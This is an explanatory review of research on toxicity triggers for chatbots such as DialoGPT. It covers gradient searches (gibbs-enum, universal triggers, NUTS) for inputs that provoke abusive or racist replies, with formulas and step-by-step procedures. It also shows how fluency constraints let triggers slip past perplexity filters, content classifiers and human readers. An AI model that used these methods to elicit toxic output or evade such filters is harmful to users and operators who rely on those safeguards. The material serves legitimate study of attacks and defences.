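# Fluent toxicity triggers for chatbots: how attacks on DialoGPT were made to look like ordinary conversation, and whether anyone noticed

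## What a toxicity trigger is and who might notice one

A toxicity trigger is an input that makes a chatbot produce abusive or hateful text. People can write triggers by hand, but since about 2018 researchers have also used search programs and language models to produce them. The sender of the trigger is called the adversary, and the chatbot is called the defender. Early searches produced universal adversarial triggers, which are short strings of unrelated words that do not read like conversation. Later researchers wanted triggers that looked like ordinary remarks, and in 2022 one team described its own as imperceptible. Whether that description fits depends on who or what is checking, since a gibberish filter, an abuse filter and a human reader will detect different things.

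### Chatbots trained on Reddit

The targets were open-domain chatbots, which will talk about anything. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why these chatbots turn abusive more easily than task-oriented systems, which do things like book a table or help an online shopper. First, they cover too many topics for anyone to inspect, some of them sensitive. Second, their training text tends to come from social media and includes insults. Microsoft discontinued Tay, a bot that answered people on Twitter, after it posted racist comments, and the South Korean chatbot Luda went offline in 2021 over hateful speech.

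DialoGPT, which Microsoft released in 2019, matters most for what follows. It builds on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained a model of this design on 147 million exchanges from Reddit threads of 2005 to 2017. They joined the turns of each thread into one long text, so that replying to someone became the same operation as continuing a document. If S is the conversation so far, made up of tokens 1 to m, and T is the reply, then

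$$p(T\mid S)=\prod_{n=m+1}^{N}p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Nothing in that product rewards politeness. A reply is probable to the extent that Reddit users tended to write such things after such remarks.

The DialoGPT team tried to keep abuse out of the training data by dropping replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and leaving out many subreddits. They still warned that the model could be offensive and might agree with unethical statements, and they held back the code that turns its probabilities into replies because the output was occasionally toxic.

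For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had DialoGPT add a reply to each of 2,000 Reddit threads and paid crowd workers to label the results. The workers labeled 179 of the replies offensive. Only 3.35% of those, about six replies, contained anything from a list of 378 bad words and phrases, compared with 66.47% of the offensive comments by Reddit users. So the blocklist seems to have removed the swearing but not the insults. DialoGPT was also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Its training data had a similar pattern: the human commenters agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones, perhaps because people who disagree with an offensive comment usually don't reply.

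A chatbot can give an abusive reply in two ways. It can produce harmful content itself, which *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls the instigator effect, or it can respond badly to harmful content from the user, which the paper calls the yea-sayer effect. A trigger can exploit either effect.

Facebook's BlenderBot shows how much politer training data can reduce toxic replies. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters on Reddit comments, using 1.5 billion comments for the larger two. They then fine-tuned the models, which means they continued training them on a smaller dataset, in this case conversations between crowd workers who had been told to avoid toxic language. They tested the smallest version with an automatic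 safety classifier. When it replied to Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies before fine-tuning and 9.5% after. When it replied to the crowd workers' small talk, the figures were 12.1% and 1.6%. After fine-tuning, its replies were therefore flagged about six times as often on Reddit threads as in small talk, and Roller and colleagues concluded that unsafe messages from users could still provoke unsafe replies.

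Text can provoke a toxic response without being abusive itself. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave language models the first halves of sentences from the web and had them complete each one 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The 48% figure makes a harmless-looking trigger plausible.

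### How a text gets a toxicity score

Counts like these come from a toxicity classifier, a model that researchers train on comments labeled by people. The most widely used is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the conversation. Perspective API gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers count a text as toxic if its score is above a threshold they choose.

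The usual threshold for calling a message toxic is 0.5. Gehman and colleagues, Si and colleagues, and Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues all used it, the last in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022). Mehrabi's team also ran two other classifiers, Toxic-bert and the safety classifier from Facebook's ParlAI toolkit, at their developers' default settings. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) set the threshold at 0.75, so a message that scores 0.6 is benign in that paper but toxic in the others.

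Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reject reading the score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a much larger share than in real conversation. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) reads the score this way, taking 0.7 to mean that seven people in ten would find the comment toxic.

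Suppose the score is exactly right for the half-and-half collection, so that 0.7 means odds of 0.7 to 0.3. In a stream where only 5% of messages are toxic, the odds for the same text become (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. A score of 0.5 is no evidence either way, so the text is as likely to be toxic as the average message in the stream. The threshold is a convention, and it probably overcounts toxic messages wherever abuse is rare.

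The service matches human judgment fairly well on average, but it can be badly wrong in single cases. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts, and agreed with the service's scores 88% of the time on the documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts. *Designing Toxic Content Classification* reports that a mildly profane compliment scored 0.83 although every human rater found it not at all toxic. A phrase with a swear word in the middle scored 0.93, and deleting the spaces around the word lowered the score to 0.21.

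The service also scores each text without the conversation around it, so a chatbot's reply of "exactly right" to a hateful remark looks clean. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, so percentages from different years are not strictly comparable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version of the service labeled 49% fewer RealToxicityPrompts openings toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after which no one will be able to recompute the percentages.

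### How improbable a text is

A language model can do more than write. Given a finished text, it can report how probable each token was in its place. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and because the product quickly becomes tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

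Longer texts have lower log-likelihoods simply because they are longer. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the average per token, reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives the four words of "I like green tea" the probabilities 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, their natural logarithms are −1.61, −3.00, −2.30 and −1.39. These average −2.07, so the perplexity is exp(2.07), or about 8. Replacing "tea" with "parliament", which the model gives a probability of 0.00001, lowers the average to −4.61 and raises the perplexity to 100, more than twelve times as high. In a forty-token message, the same swap would raise the perplexity by only about 29%, because the change is averaged over more tokens.

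GPT-2 and DialoGPT choose among 50,257 tokens. As a reference point, a model that gave every token the same chance would assign each one a probability of 1/50,257, whose logarithm is −10.8. The average negative log-probability would then be 10.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), and the perplexity would be exp(log 50,257) = 50,257, the size of the vocabulary. A text can have an even higher perplexity if the model spreads its probability over sensible continuations and the text contains none of them. Mehrabi and colleagues found that ordinary DialoGPT conversations had a much lower average perplexity under GPT-2, about 39, or 3.7 nats per token.

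Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Roller and colleagues warn that the perplexity figures for their smallest BlenderBot are not comparable with those for the larger two, because the models have different vocabularies. Perplexity also depends on whether the model scores a message alone or as the next turn of a conversation. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" is an ordinary sentence, but it is less probable in the middle of a chat about tomatoes.

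### What "imperceptible" can mean for text

The word comes from attacks on image classifiers. A digital photograph stores the color of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker can change the classifier's answer by shifting many of those numbers by a step or two, and a person comparing the two pictures side by side sees no difference.

Even a one-token change to a text is visible to anyone who reads it. A trigger in a conversation often has no original to compare it with, so the only available test is whether it looks like something a person might have said at that point. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore call an attack imperceptible if it fits the conversation in coherence, relevance and fluency. Someone looking for attacks might still notice a message that meets this standard.

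### Three kinds of noticer

A statistical filter computes the perplexity of each incoming message and blocks those above a set limit. It catches jumbled strings of words but does not assess what a message means.

A content filter uses a word list or a toxicity classifier to detect abuse. An operator can apply it to the incoming message, the chatbot's reply, or both. Much of the research uses the same classifiers to judge whether an attack has worked, so abuse that a classifier misses gets past the filter and is also left out of the count of successful attacks.

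The human reader may be the chatbot's user, a moderator going through logs or a paid rater. People can notice that a message is garbled, changes the subject, is hostile or seems to come from a machine. A study that tests whether people notice one of these traits has not tested the others.

The six messages below might turn up in a chat about growing tomatoes. The verdicts are plausible guesses, with both filters scoring each message on its own.

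| Message | Statistical filter | Content filter | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ladder the soup Tuesday of bricks" | stops it | passes it | finds it meaningless |
| "Oh shut up, you silly old goat." | passes it | may stop it | finds it rude |
| "Damn, those tomatoes are gorgeous!" | passes it | may stop it | takes it as a compliment |
| "Sungold F1, sown 3/3, potted on 9/4, no blight" | may stop it | passes it | finds it normal, if a gardener |
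| "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" | passes it | passes it | notices the change of subject |
| "What sort of people ruin a community garden?" | passes it | passes it | probably notices nothing |

The compliment and the planting note are included because filters also stop innocent messages. An operator who sets the perplexity limit low enough to catch every odd string will block some gardeners' messages too.

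The question about the community garden is fluent, polite and on topic, but it also invites a complaint about a group of people. The chatbot was trained on Reddit conversations, where such complaints are common. If its reply is toxic, a filter on incoming messages has already let the question through, and only a check on the reply could still catch the toxicity.

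## 2018 to 2019: the first trigger searches, with and without a fluency constraint

The first automatic searches for toxicity triggers predate DialoGPT. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) asked whether any message would make a well-trained chatbot favor an abusive reply, and whether an ordinary user might plausibly send that message. To steer the search toward plausible messages, they added a language model's score for the message. The better-known paper on universal adversarial triggers, from August 2019, had no such constraint, and its triggers for GPT-2 were gibberish.

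He and Glass trained their own chatbots with the design that was standard before GPT-2, in which one neural network reads the user's message and another writes the reply word by word. In the simpler version, the writing network receives only a summary of the message, while in the attention version it has access to every word of the message at each step. The training conversations came from Ubuntu (chat logs in which people get help with the Ubuntu operating system), Switchboard (transcribed telephone calls on assigned topics) and OpenSubtitles (movie dialogue). Movie characters insult and threaten each other, but the speakers in Ubuntu and Switchboard are friendly, so He and Glass did not expect abuse from chatbots trained on those two collections.

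They wrote 200 hostile sentences and expanded them to 1,000 with small variations, such as an added "well" or "oh". The list includes threats, insults and plain refusals to help, so some of it is milder than the hate speech in later work. For each sentence, the program searched for a message that would make the chatbot likely to reply with exactly that sentence.

### What counts as a hit

A chatbot can choose each word of its reply by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, or by sampling, which draws the next word at random in proportion to its probability. Sampling occasionally produces an improbable reply. He and Glass count a greedy hit when a trigger makes the chatbot produce the target sentence under greedy decoding.

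Sampling required a threshold, because nearly every sentence has some probability. The threshold was the average log-probability per word that the chatbot gives to the replies people wrote in test conversations. For the attention model on Ubuntu this is −3.93, or a probability of about 2% per word.

Under the average criterion, a trigger succeeds if the target's average log-probability per word is above the threshold, so a target can pass even if one of its words is very unlikely. Suppose the target is a four-word reply ending in an insult, and the chatbot gives the four words and the end-of-sentence marker the probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.0005 and 0.5. The logarithms average −2.46, which is above the threshold of −3.93, even though the chatbot would choose the insult only once in 2,000 tries. This reply fails the strict criterion, which requires every word's log-probability to be above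 the threshold.

A strict hit means that the chatbot assigns every word of the hostile sentence at least the probability that it assigns, on average, to the words of a human reply. The sentence as a whole is still unlikely. For example, five tokens at 2% each have a joint probability of about three in a billion. Any particular human reply is improbable too, because a person could say so many things.

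### Searching for messages a user might send

The search looks for the trigger *x* that gives the lowest value of

$$L(x;y)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_{\text{chat}}(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)+\lambda R(x)$$

where *y* is the target reply of *m* words. The first term falls as the chatbot finds the target more probable. R(x) is the logarithm of the trigger's perplexity under a separate language model, which He and Glass trained on the same conversations. They set λ to 1 when they wanted fluent triggers and to 0 when they did not care.

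With λ at 1, a trigger's average log-probability under the language model must also be higher than the average for test text, which on Ubuntu is −4.12, a perplexity of about 62. Once the current trigger meets this limit, the program switches R(x) off and works on the target alone. If a later change drops the trigger below the limit, the program switches R(x) back on. It therefore does not sacrifice the target to make the message more ordinary than the limit requires. Similarly, it largely ignores target words that already clear their threshold and works on the rest.

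Finding the best words is awkward because there is nothing halfway between two words. He and Glass first tried to get around this by letting the input vary continuously, as one can with the pixels of an image. For a list of 500 ordinary Ubuntu replies, they found inputs that produced 95% of them. When they added a penalty to keep the inputs close to real words, they still got 63.4%. But after they replaced each input with the nearest actual words, not one of the 500 replies came out. They concluded that the search had to stay among real words at every step, and designed a procedure that they call gibbs-enum:

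1. Start with a random message. For a fluent trigger, let the language model write it.
2. Take the first word and compute the gradient of L at that position. The gradient estimates, for every word in the vocabulary at once, how much L would fall if that word took the place.
3. Try the 100 most promising words one by one, running the chatbot each time, and keep whichever gives the lowest L.
4. Go on to the next position and repeat. After the last position, start again at the first, and stop when a full pass brings no improvement or after 50 passes.

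He and Glass ran this procedure from ten different starting messages for each target and kept the best result. Trying all 30,000 words of the Ubuntu vocabulary in each place of a 15-word message would take 450,000 runs of the chatbot per pass. The shortlist in step 3 reduces that to 1,500.

To check that the procedure could find triggers known to exist, they ran it on replies the Ubuntu chatbots had given under greedy decoding. It found a trigger for 82.8% of the attention model's replies and 65% of the simpler model's. Since it missed the rest, its hit rates for hostile sentences are lower bounds.

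### What the constraint cost

For the attention model, the search hit the following shares of the 1,000 hostile sentences.

| Conversations | Strict hits, any trigger | Strict hits, fluent trigger | Average hits, any trigger | Average hits, fluent trigger | Greedy hits, any trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.7% | 10.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 0.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 0% |
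| OpenSubtitles | 29.4% | 9.8% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 6.6% |

The fluency requirement reduced strict hits by about two fifths on Ubuntu and two thirds on OpenSubtitles, but it reduced hits under the average criterion by only about a sixth on each. With the requirement, the strict hit rate was slightly lower on OpenSubtitles than on Ubuntu, although movie dialogue contains far more hostility for a chatbot to learn from than technical support does.

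He and Glass also repeated the count with thresholds lowered by log 2, so that each word needed only half the probability. The strict rate for fluent triggers on Ubuntu then rose from 10.2% to 15.2%. They found this alarming because a reply that falls short of the original threshold by a factor of two per word can still turn up in sampling. If it has five words, seeing it would take about 32 times as many samples.

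The greedy column is almost empty because greedy decoding produces a hostile reply only if each of its words is the most probable word in the vocabulary at its position, and chatbots of this kind rank bland words highest. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, found that a single stock reply along the lines of "I don't know" made up around 30% of what their models produced. In the 2018 paper they also built a toy model that maps one word to the next, letter by letter, and fed it all of the roughly 1.3 billion possible six-character inputs. None produced any of 500 hostile strings. The few greedy hits on OpenSubtitles probably reflect the hostile lines in the training data. They all came from unconstrained triggers, and He and Glass did not define a fluent version of this measure because there were so few greedy hits.

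The fluent Ubuntu triggers could mostly pass for messages in a support channel, where grammar is loose. Many of the Switchboard triggers would not pass as natural messages because they repeat "I" or "do" over and over. People repeat themselves like this on the telephone, and the language model was trained on transcripts of their calls, so it gave the repetition a high probability. He and Glass describe the constrained triggers as much more grammatical than the unconstrained ones, but this was their own impression from the examples. Their constraint also covers only fluency. The language model scored each trigger as an isolated sentence, and these chatbots saw only one message at a time, so there was no earlier conversation for a trigger to fit.

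The Ubuntu results also suggest how a harmless topic can lead to a hostile reply. Users of the support channel often ask how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a running program, and some jokingly apply the word to people. After a question about stopping a program, the chatbot gives a high probability to a death threat. More than 70% of the hostile sentences that fluent triggers hit strictly on Ubuntu do not occur in the training conversations, even inside a longer sentence, so deleting those sentences from the data would have made no difference. He and Glass attribute the problem to training that only gives a model examples of what to say.

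In a follow-up paper, He and Glass tried to train the chatbot to resist these triggers. For each hostile sentence, the program finds a trigger, adjusts the chatbot to make the sentence less probable after that trigger, and then takes an ordinary training step to preserve the chatbot's ability to converse. It repeats this until the trigger no longer works, then searches for a new one. On Ubuntu, strict hits with fluent triggers fell from 7.8% to 0.2% for the 500 sentences in the training list, and from 5.2% to 1.4% for 500 similar sentences outside it. On OpenSubtitles they fell proportionally less, from 19.2% to 5.2% and from 13.6% to 6.6% respectively. He and Glass measured the improvement with the same search that had supplied the training examples, so another kind of search might still find triggers.

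### Universal triggers

A gibbs-enum trigger has one target sentence and is the user's entire message. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short string that an attacker could put in front of any text. Someone who finds such a string can share it with others, who can then use it without access to the model. Wallace and colleagues found these triggers for classifiers, question-answering systems and GPT-2.

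For GPT-2 they could not aim at a single sentence, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written and no one sentence would follow from every text. They aimed at a type of content instead, using a set Y of racist texts and a set T of user inputs. The trigger, which they write as t_adv, should minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Y,\;t\sim T}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\big(1-p(y_i\mid t_{adv},t,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

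The value falls as GPT-2 assigns higher probability to the words of the racist texts. Nobody can list all racist texts or all user inputs, so Wallace and colleagues began with samples of racist and non-racist tweets. They then found that thirty racist statements of about ten words each, which they wrote themselves, worked just as well, even with no user input.

With this loss, one improbable word in a target hardly matters, whereas with He and Glass's it can ruin the target. If the probability of a target word rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, He and Glass's term for that word improves by 4.6, while log(1 − p) improves by only 0.01. This loss therefore suits a search for a general kind of content, because a trigger can succeed by making some of the words in the thirty statements much more likely without making any whole statement likely.

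The search begins with a meaningless string, which for GPT-2 was the token "a" six times over. Inside the model, every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. If e is the embedding of the token now in position i and e′ that of a possible replacement, the search estimates the effect of the swap as

$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

The second factor is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. Computing the estimate for all 50,257 tokens takes less time than running the model once. Wallace and colleagues then tested the 100 best candidates for each position on the actual loss and kept the best one before moving to the next position. They continued until the trigger stopped changing. They took the estimate from HotFlip, an earlier method of attacking text classifiers. They note that He and Glass had suggested a similar way of testing several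 candidates per position.

For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the search returned a string of word fragments ending in the name of a racial group. Wallace and colleagues had the model write 100 texts from the trigger alone and labeled 98% of them by hand as racial or offensive in some way and 63% as explicitly racist. When they used only the group's name as the prompt, 2% of the texts were explicitly racist, so the rest of the string mattered. Replacing the name with that of another group preserved the effect. The search had never used the 345-million-parameter version, but 58% of the texts that model wrote from the same trigger were explicitly racist.

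In the appendix, the shares of the four labels for the smaller model add up to 110%, although each text should have just one label, so at least one of the shares is wrong. The 100 texts also had no user input after the trigger, so the counts do not measure how well the trigger works in front of other people's text, which is what makes it universal. Wallace and colleagues illustrate that property with examples for GPT-2, which is not a chatbot.

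Wallace and colleagues mainly treated the question of whether anyone would notice their triggers as one of length. They write that longer triggers work better, while shorter ones are "more stealthy". In their tests on movie reviews, one model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger. They call the GPT-2 trigger "nonsensical" and leave grammatical triggers to future research. The year before, He and Glass had put a fluency constraint into a search against chatbots, in a paper that Wallace and colleagues cite. The later research on DialoGPT nevertheless started from Wallace and colleagues' search, and in 2022 a team added a language-model term to it and called the result UAT-LM.

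### Why an unconstrained search ends in gibberish

The GPT-2 loss doesn't depend on whether the trigger is readable. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible strings of six GPT-2 tokens, and hardly any of them are phrases that a person would write, so a program that ranks them only by their effect on the output is unlikely to find one. In He and Glass's study, the same procedure on the same chatbots usually gave ungrammatical triggers when λ was set to 0.

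The replacement step also contributes to the nonsense. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), who studied triggers for movie-review classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, blame updating each token separately. The best token for one position may make no sense next to its neighbors. This can't be the whole explanation, because gibbs-enum also changes one word at a time and still produced fairly grammatical triggers once its search included a language-model score. Candidate triggers can stray far from English. When Arockiaraj and colleagues added perplexity to the loss, they had to scale it down heavily because it ranged up to 100,000, about twice the perplexity of a model that gives every GPT-2 token the same probability.

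In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied what the individual tokens in such strings do. They searched for ten-token prompts that would make a language model produce a given harmless sentence, then deleted tokens one at a time. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the output. Some tokens seem to be there only because the search has to fill a fixed number of places. Most pairs of neighboring tokens in these prompts never occur in the model's training text, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common as pairs in natural text. This would be expected from a loss that scores only the output, since the last token directly precedes the output and the others need not fit together.

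An unconstrained search also tends to pick unusual tokens. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared optimized prompts with natural ones that had the same effect and found that the optimized ones relied more on tokens that were rare in the training data. They suggest that these tokens may give a stronger signal during the search because the model has learned less about them.

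The GPT-2 trigger still carries some meaning, although it reads as gibberish. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, compared GPT-2's internal representation of the trigger with its representations of ordinary sentences on various subjects. The trigger lay closest to the racist statements it had been optimized for and to other racist text. On this account, the model responds to the trigger much as it would to a readable racist opening. Subhash and colleagues also tested all 24 orders of the trigger's four words. Only six produced coherent racist text, and five of those ended with the group's name, which fits Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that the last token plays a special role. Subhash and colleagues ran the reordering test on only one trigger, and they caution that their method of comparing representations,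 which compresses 768 dimensions into far fewer, may give an incomplete picture.

Researchers mostly assumed that people would spot strings like these. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, write that early triggers for text classifiers are meaningless and therefore easy for humans to detect. That is surely true when someone reads the message, but for a chatbot whose incoming messages nobody reads, the relevant check would be a perplexity filter.

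Besides adding a language-model term to the search, an attacker can keep triggers readable by training a text generator to write them. In September 2019, Liu, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Say What I Want* on a chatbot trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They fed it 160,000 Twitter posts, collected its replies, and trained a second model to take a reply and write a post that might have caused it. Then they improved this model by trial and error. It wrote a message for a target reply, the chatbot answered, and the reward was higher the closer the answer came to the target in meaning. The method needs only the chatbot's answers, so it also works on systems whose internals the attacker cannot see, where a gradient search is impossible. The reward has no fluency term, so only the initial training on real posts pulls the messages toward normal English.

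## 2020 to 2021: natural triggers for text classifiers and human attackers against chatbots

In 2020 two teams attacked text classifiers with triggers that were much closer to English than earlier ones, which they found by combining a gradient search with a text generator. Among the teams working on chatbots, one searched for triggers for DialoGPT and got nonsense strings, and another paid people to provoke DialoGPT and similar systems in ordinary language.

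### Searching the input of a text generator

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative and another that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Like Wallace and colleagues, they wanted a single string that works in front of any text. They called their method Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS).

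NUTS searches for a trigger by changing the input to a text generator, rather than by editing the trigger's words directly. The generator is an adversarially regularized autoencoder, which has two parts. The first learns to compress a sentence into a list of numbers and rebuild the sentence from that list. The second learns to turn random vectors into lists of the same kind. After training, the two parts together can turn a random vector into a sentence-like string of words.

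The search starts from a random noise vector n₀ and moves it in small steps:

$$n_{k+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(n_0)}\big[\,n_k+\eta\,\nabla_{n_k}\mathcal{L}(F([t;x]),y)\,\big]$$

Here t is the trigger that the generator writes from the current noise, x is a review, F is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the classifier's prediction moves away from the correct label, so each step makes the trigger more misleading. Π is a correction that moves the noise back to a distance ε from its starting point whenever a step takes it further than that.

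The ball keeps the triggers readable because the generator produces sensible text only from noise similar to its training noise. Song and colleagues tried values of ε from 2 to 50 and chose 10. Smaller balls contained too few effective triggers, and larger ones produced unnatural text.

He and Glass's continuous search failed once they converted its results to real words, but the generator in NUTS produces real words at every step. Choosing a word normally blocks the gradient because the choice is discrete, so Song and colleagues used a standard workaround that samples a single word but still lets an approximate gradient through.

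They ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starting points and ranked the resulting triggers by

$$m_1+0.05\,m_2$$

where m₁ is the classifier's remaining accuracy, as a fraction, and m₂ is the trigger's average loss per token under GPT-2, in nats. Lower is better for both. With this weight, one nat of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

For negative reviews, the ranking barely weakened the attack. Without it, the best eight-word trigger left the classifier 7.68% accurate and had a GPT-2 loss of 8.88. With it, accuracy was 8.55% and the loss was 6.65, which lowered perplexity from about 7,200 to about 770. Among the 256 candidates, accuracy and GPT-2 loss were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), so the more fluent candidates were not generally weaker. A perplexity of 770 is still far above the 39 that Mehrabi and colleagues measured for ordinary DialoGPT conversations,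 although a short fragment without context will usually have a higher perplexity than a conversation.

### How strong the natural triggers were

The film-review classifier was 82.57% accurate on negative reviews without a trigger. The table gives its accuracy with a trigger, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. UAT is Wallace and colleagues' search. For the controls in the last two columns, Song and colleagues used no gradient search and kept the most effective of 256 random candidates.

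| Trigger length | NUTS | UAT | Best random phrase from the generator | Best random string of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 19.96% | 9.10% | 66.78% | 32.79% |
| 5 words | 17.11% | 5.26% | 43.75% | 23.90% |
| 8 words | 8.55% | 2.85% | 39.69% | 20.07% |

Random phrases from the generator were about half as effective as random words by this measure, so readable text seems to make a weak trigger. The gradient search made up most of the difference. With eight-word triggers, the classifier misclassified more than 91% of negative reviews under NUTS and about 97% under UAT. The gap between the two methods was wider for positive reviews, where accuracy fell from 89.00% to 26.95% with NUTS and to 15.51% with UAT.

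The results on the other classifier are weaker evidence for the method, because choosing the best of 256 random phrases worked almost as well. For pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, NUTS and UAT both lowered accuracy from 89.76% to zero, and the best random phrase lowered it to 0.03%.

An attacker may not need access to the target model. Triggers that Song and colleagues found on one film-review classifier also lowered the accuracy of another, built on the language model BERT, by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

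The three-word trigger for negative reviews is an ordinary noun phrase about energy efficiency. The eight-word one is a fragment about children and parents, with a singular article before a plural noun. Two online grammar checkers found errors in 12.50% and 21.88% of the words in the NUTS triggers for film reviews, a modest improvement on 15.63% and 28.13% for UAT. NUTS had a clearer advantage in word frequency. The words in one UAT trigger appeared 14 times on average in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of real reviews, so a simple check of word frequency could catch that trigger.

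### What readers thought of them

Song and colleagues also collected human judgments, which most earlier researchers had not done. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and got five judgments for each item. The triggers were three, five and eight words long.

The first task had 450 pairs, each with one NUTS trigger and one UAT trigger. Workers chose the more natural trigger or answered "not sure". When the triggers appeared alone, 77.78% of the judgments favored NUTS, 10.93% favored UAT and 11.29% were unsure. When each trigger appeared before a real text, the figures were 61.16%, 21.69% and 17.15%. The advantage may have shrunk because the two items now shared most of their words, or because even a fluent trigger is unrelated to the text that follows it.

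This task compares NUTS with gibberish, so a large majority shows only that its triggers are less strange than gibberish. In the second, more informative task, workers judged whether each of 675 single texts, 225 of each kind, was natural.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text with a NUTS trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| Real text with a UAT trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |
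| Real text alone | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |

Workers judged the NUTS texts natural about twice as often as the UAT texts and about half as often as real ones. They called half of the NUTS texts unnatural, three and a half times the rate for real text. The ratings of real text also make it possible to calculate how well workers told attacked texts from real ones, after accounting for their tendency to call any text unnatural.

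Workers earned one cent per judgment, about $56 in total, and some may not have read closely. That could explain why they accepted texts that began with gibberish almost a quarter of the time. But the question told them to look for something unnatural, and people who read reviews for other reasons might miss more. Song and colleagues conclude that attacks can be harder to detect than researchers had thought. Their results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the triggers are unnoticeable.

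### A fluent sentence around one word

Song and colleagues left sentiment words out of their triggers so that a trigger could not simply turn a bad review into a good one. The same problem was central to *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020), which attacked a fact-checking classifier. The classifier reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

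They began with Wallace and colleagues' search but limited the trigger to one word. They measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of claims with a given label that the fact checker finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. Triggers lowered the fact checker's average F1 over the three labels from 0.866 to 0.602. The most effective triggers were often words like "nothing" and "nobody". But putting "nobody" in front of a true claim tends to make it false, so the fact checker was often right to change its verdict.

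To fix this, Atanasova and colleagues added a second model to the search that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. A trigger now had to mislead the fact checker while keeping the claim's meaning close to the original. They weighted these aims 0.6 and 0.4, because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting word. Negations almost disappeared from the top triggers, and the attack became much weaker, with the fact checker's F1 recovering to 0.763. For triggers meant to make supported claims look refuted, F1 rose from 0.060 to 0.702. Much of the original attack's strength therefore seems to have come from changing the correct answer.

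A stray word in front of a sentence still reads badly, though a perplexity filter might not catch it. Adding the triggers raised the claims' average perplexity only from 11.92 to 12.96. For fluency, Atanasova and colleagues turned to GPT-2, in three steps:

1. They trained GPT-2 on claims and evidence. Each training example began with five words, one from the real claim and four at random, so the model learned to pick out a word that fitted and write a claim with it.
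2. They gave the trained model five trigger words and a piece of evidence, and it wrote a new claim.
3. They kept a claim only if it contained a trigger word and if a separate model judged that it had the intended relation to the evidence.

Given evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean, and trigger words that included "major", GPT-2 wrote that Cyprus is a major tourist destination, which the fact checker got wrong. A reader would find nothing odd in this claim, because the trigger is just one of its words. Other claims were grammatical but made little sense, such as one that Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region.

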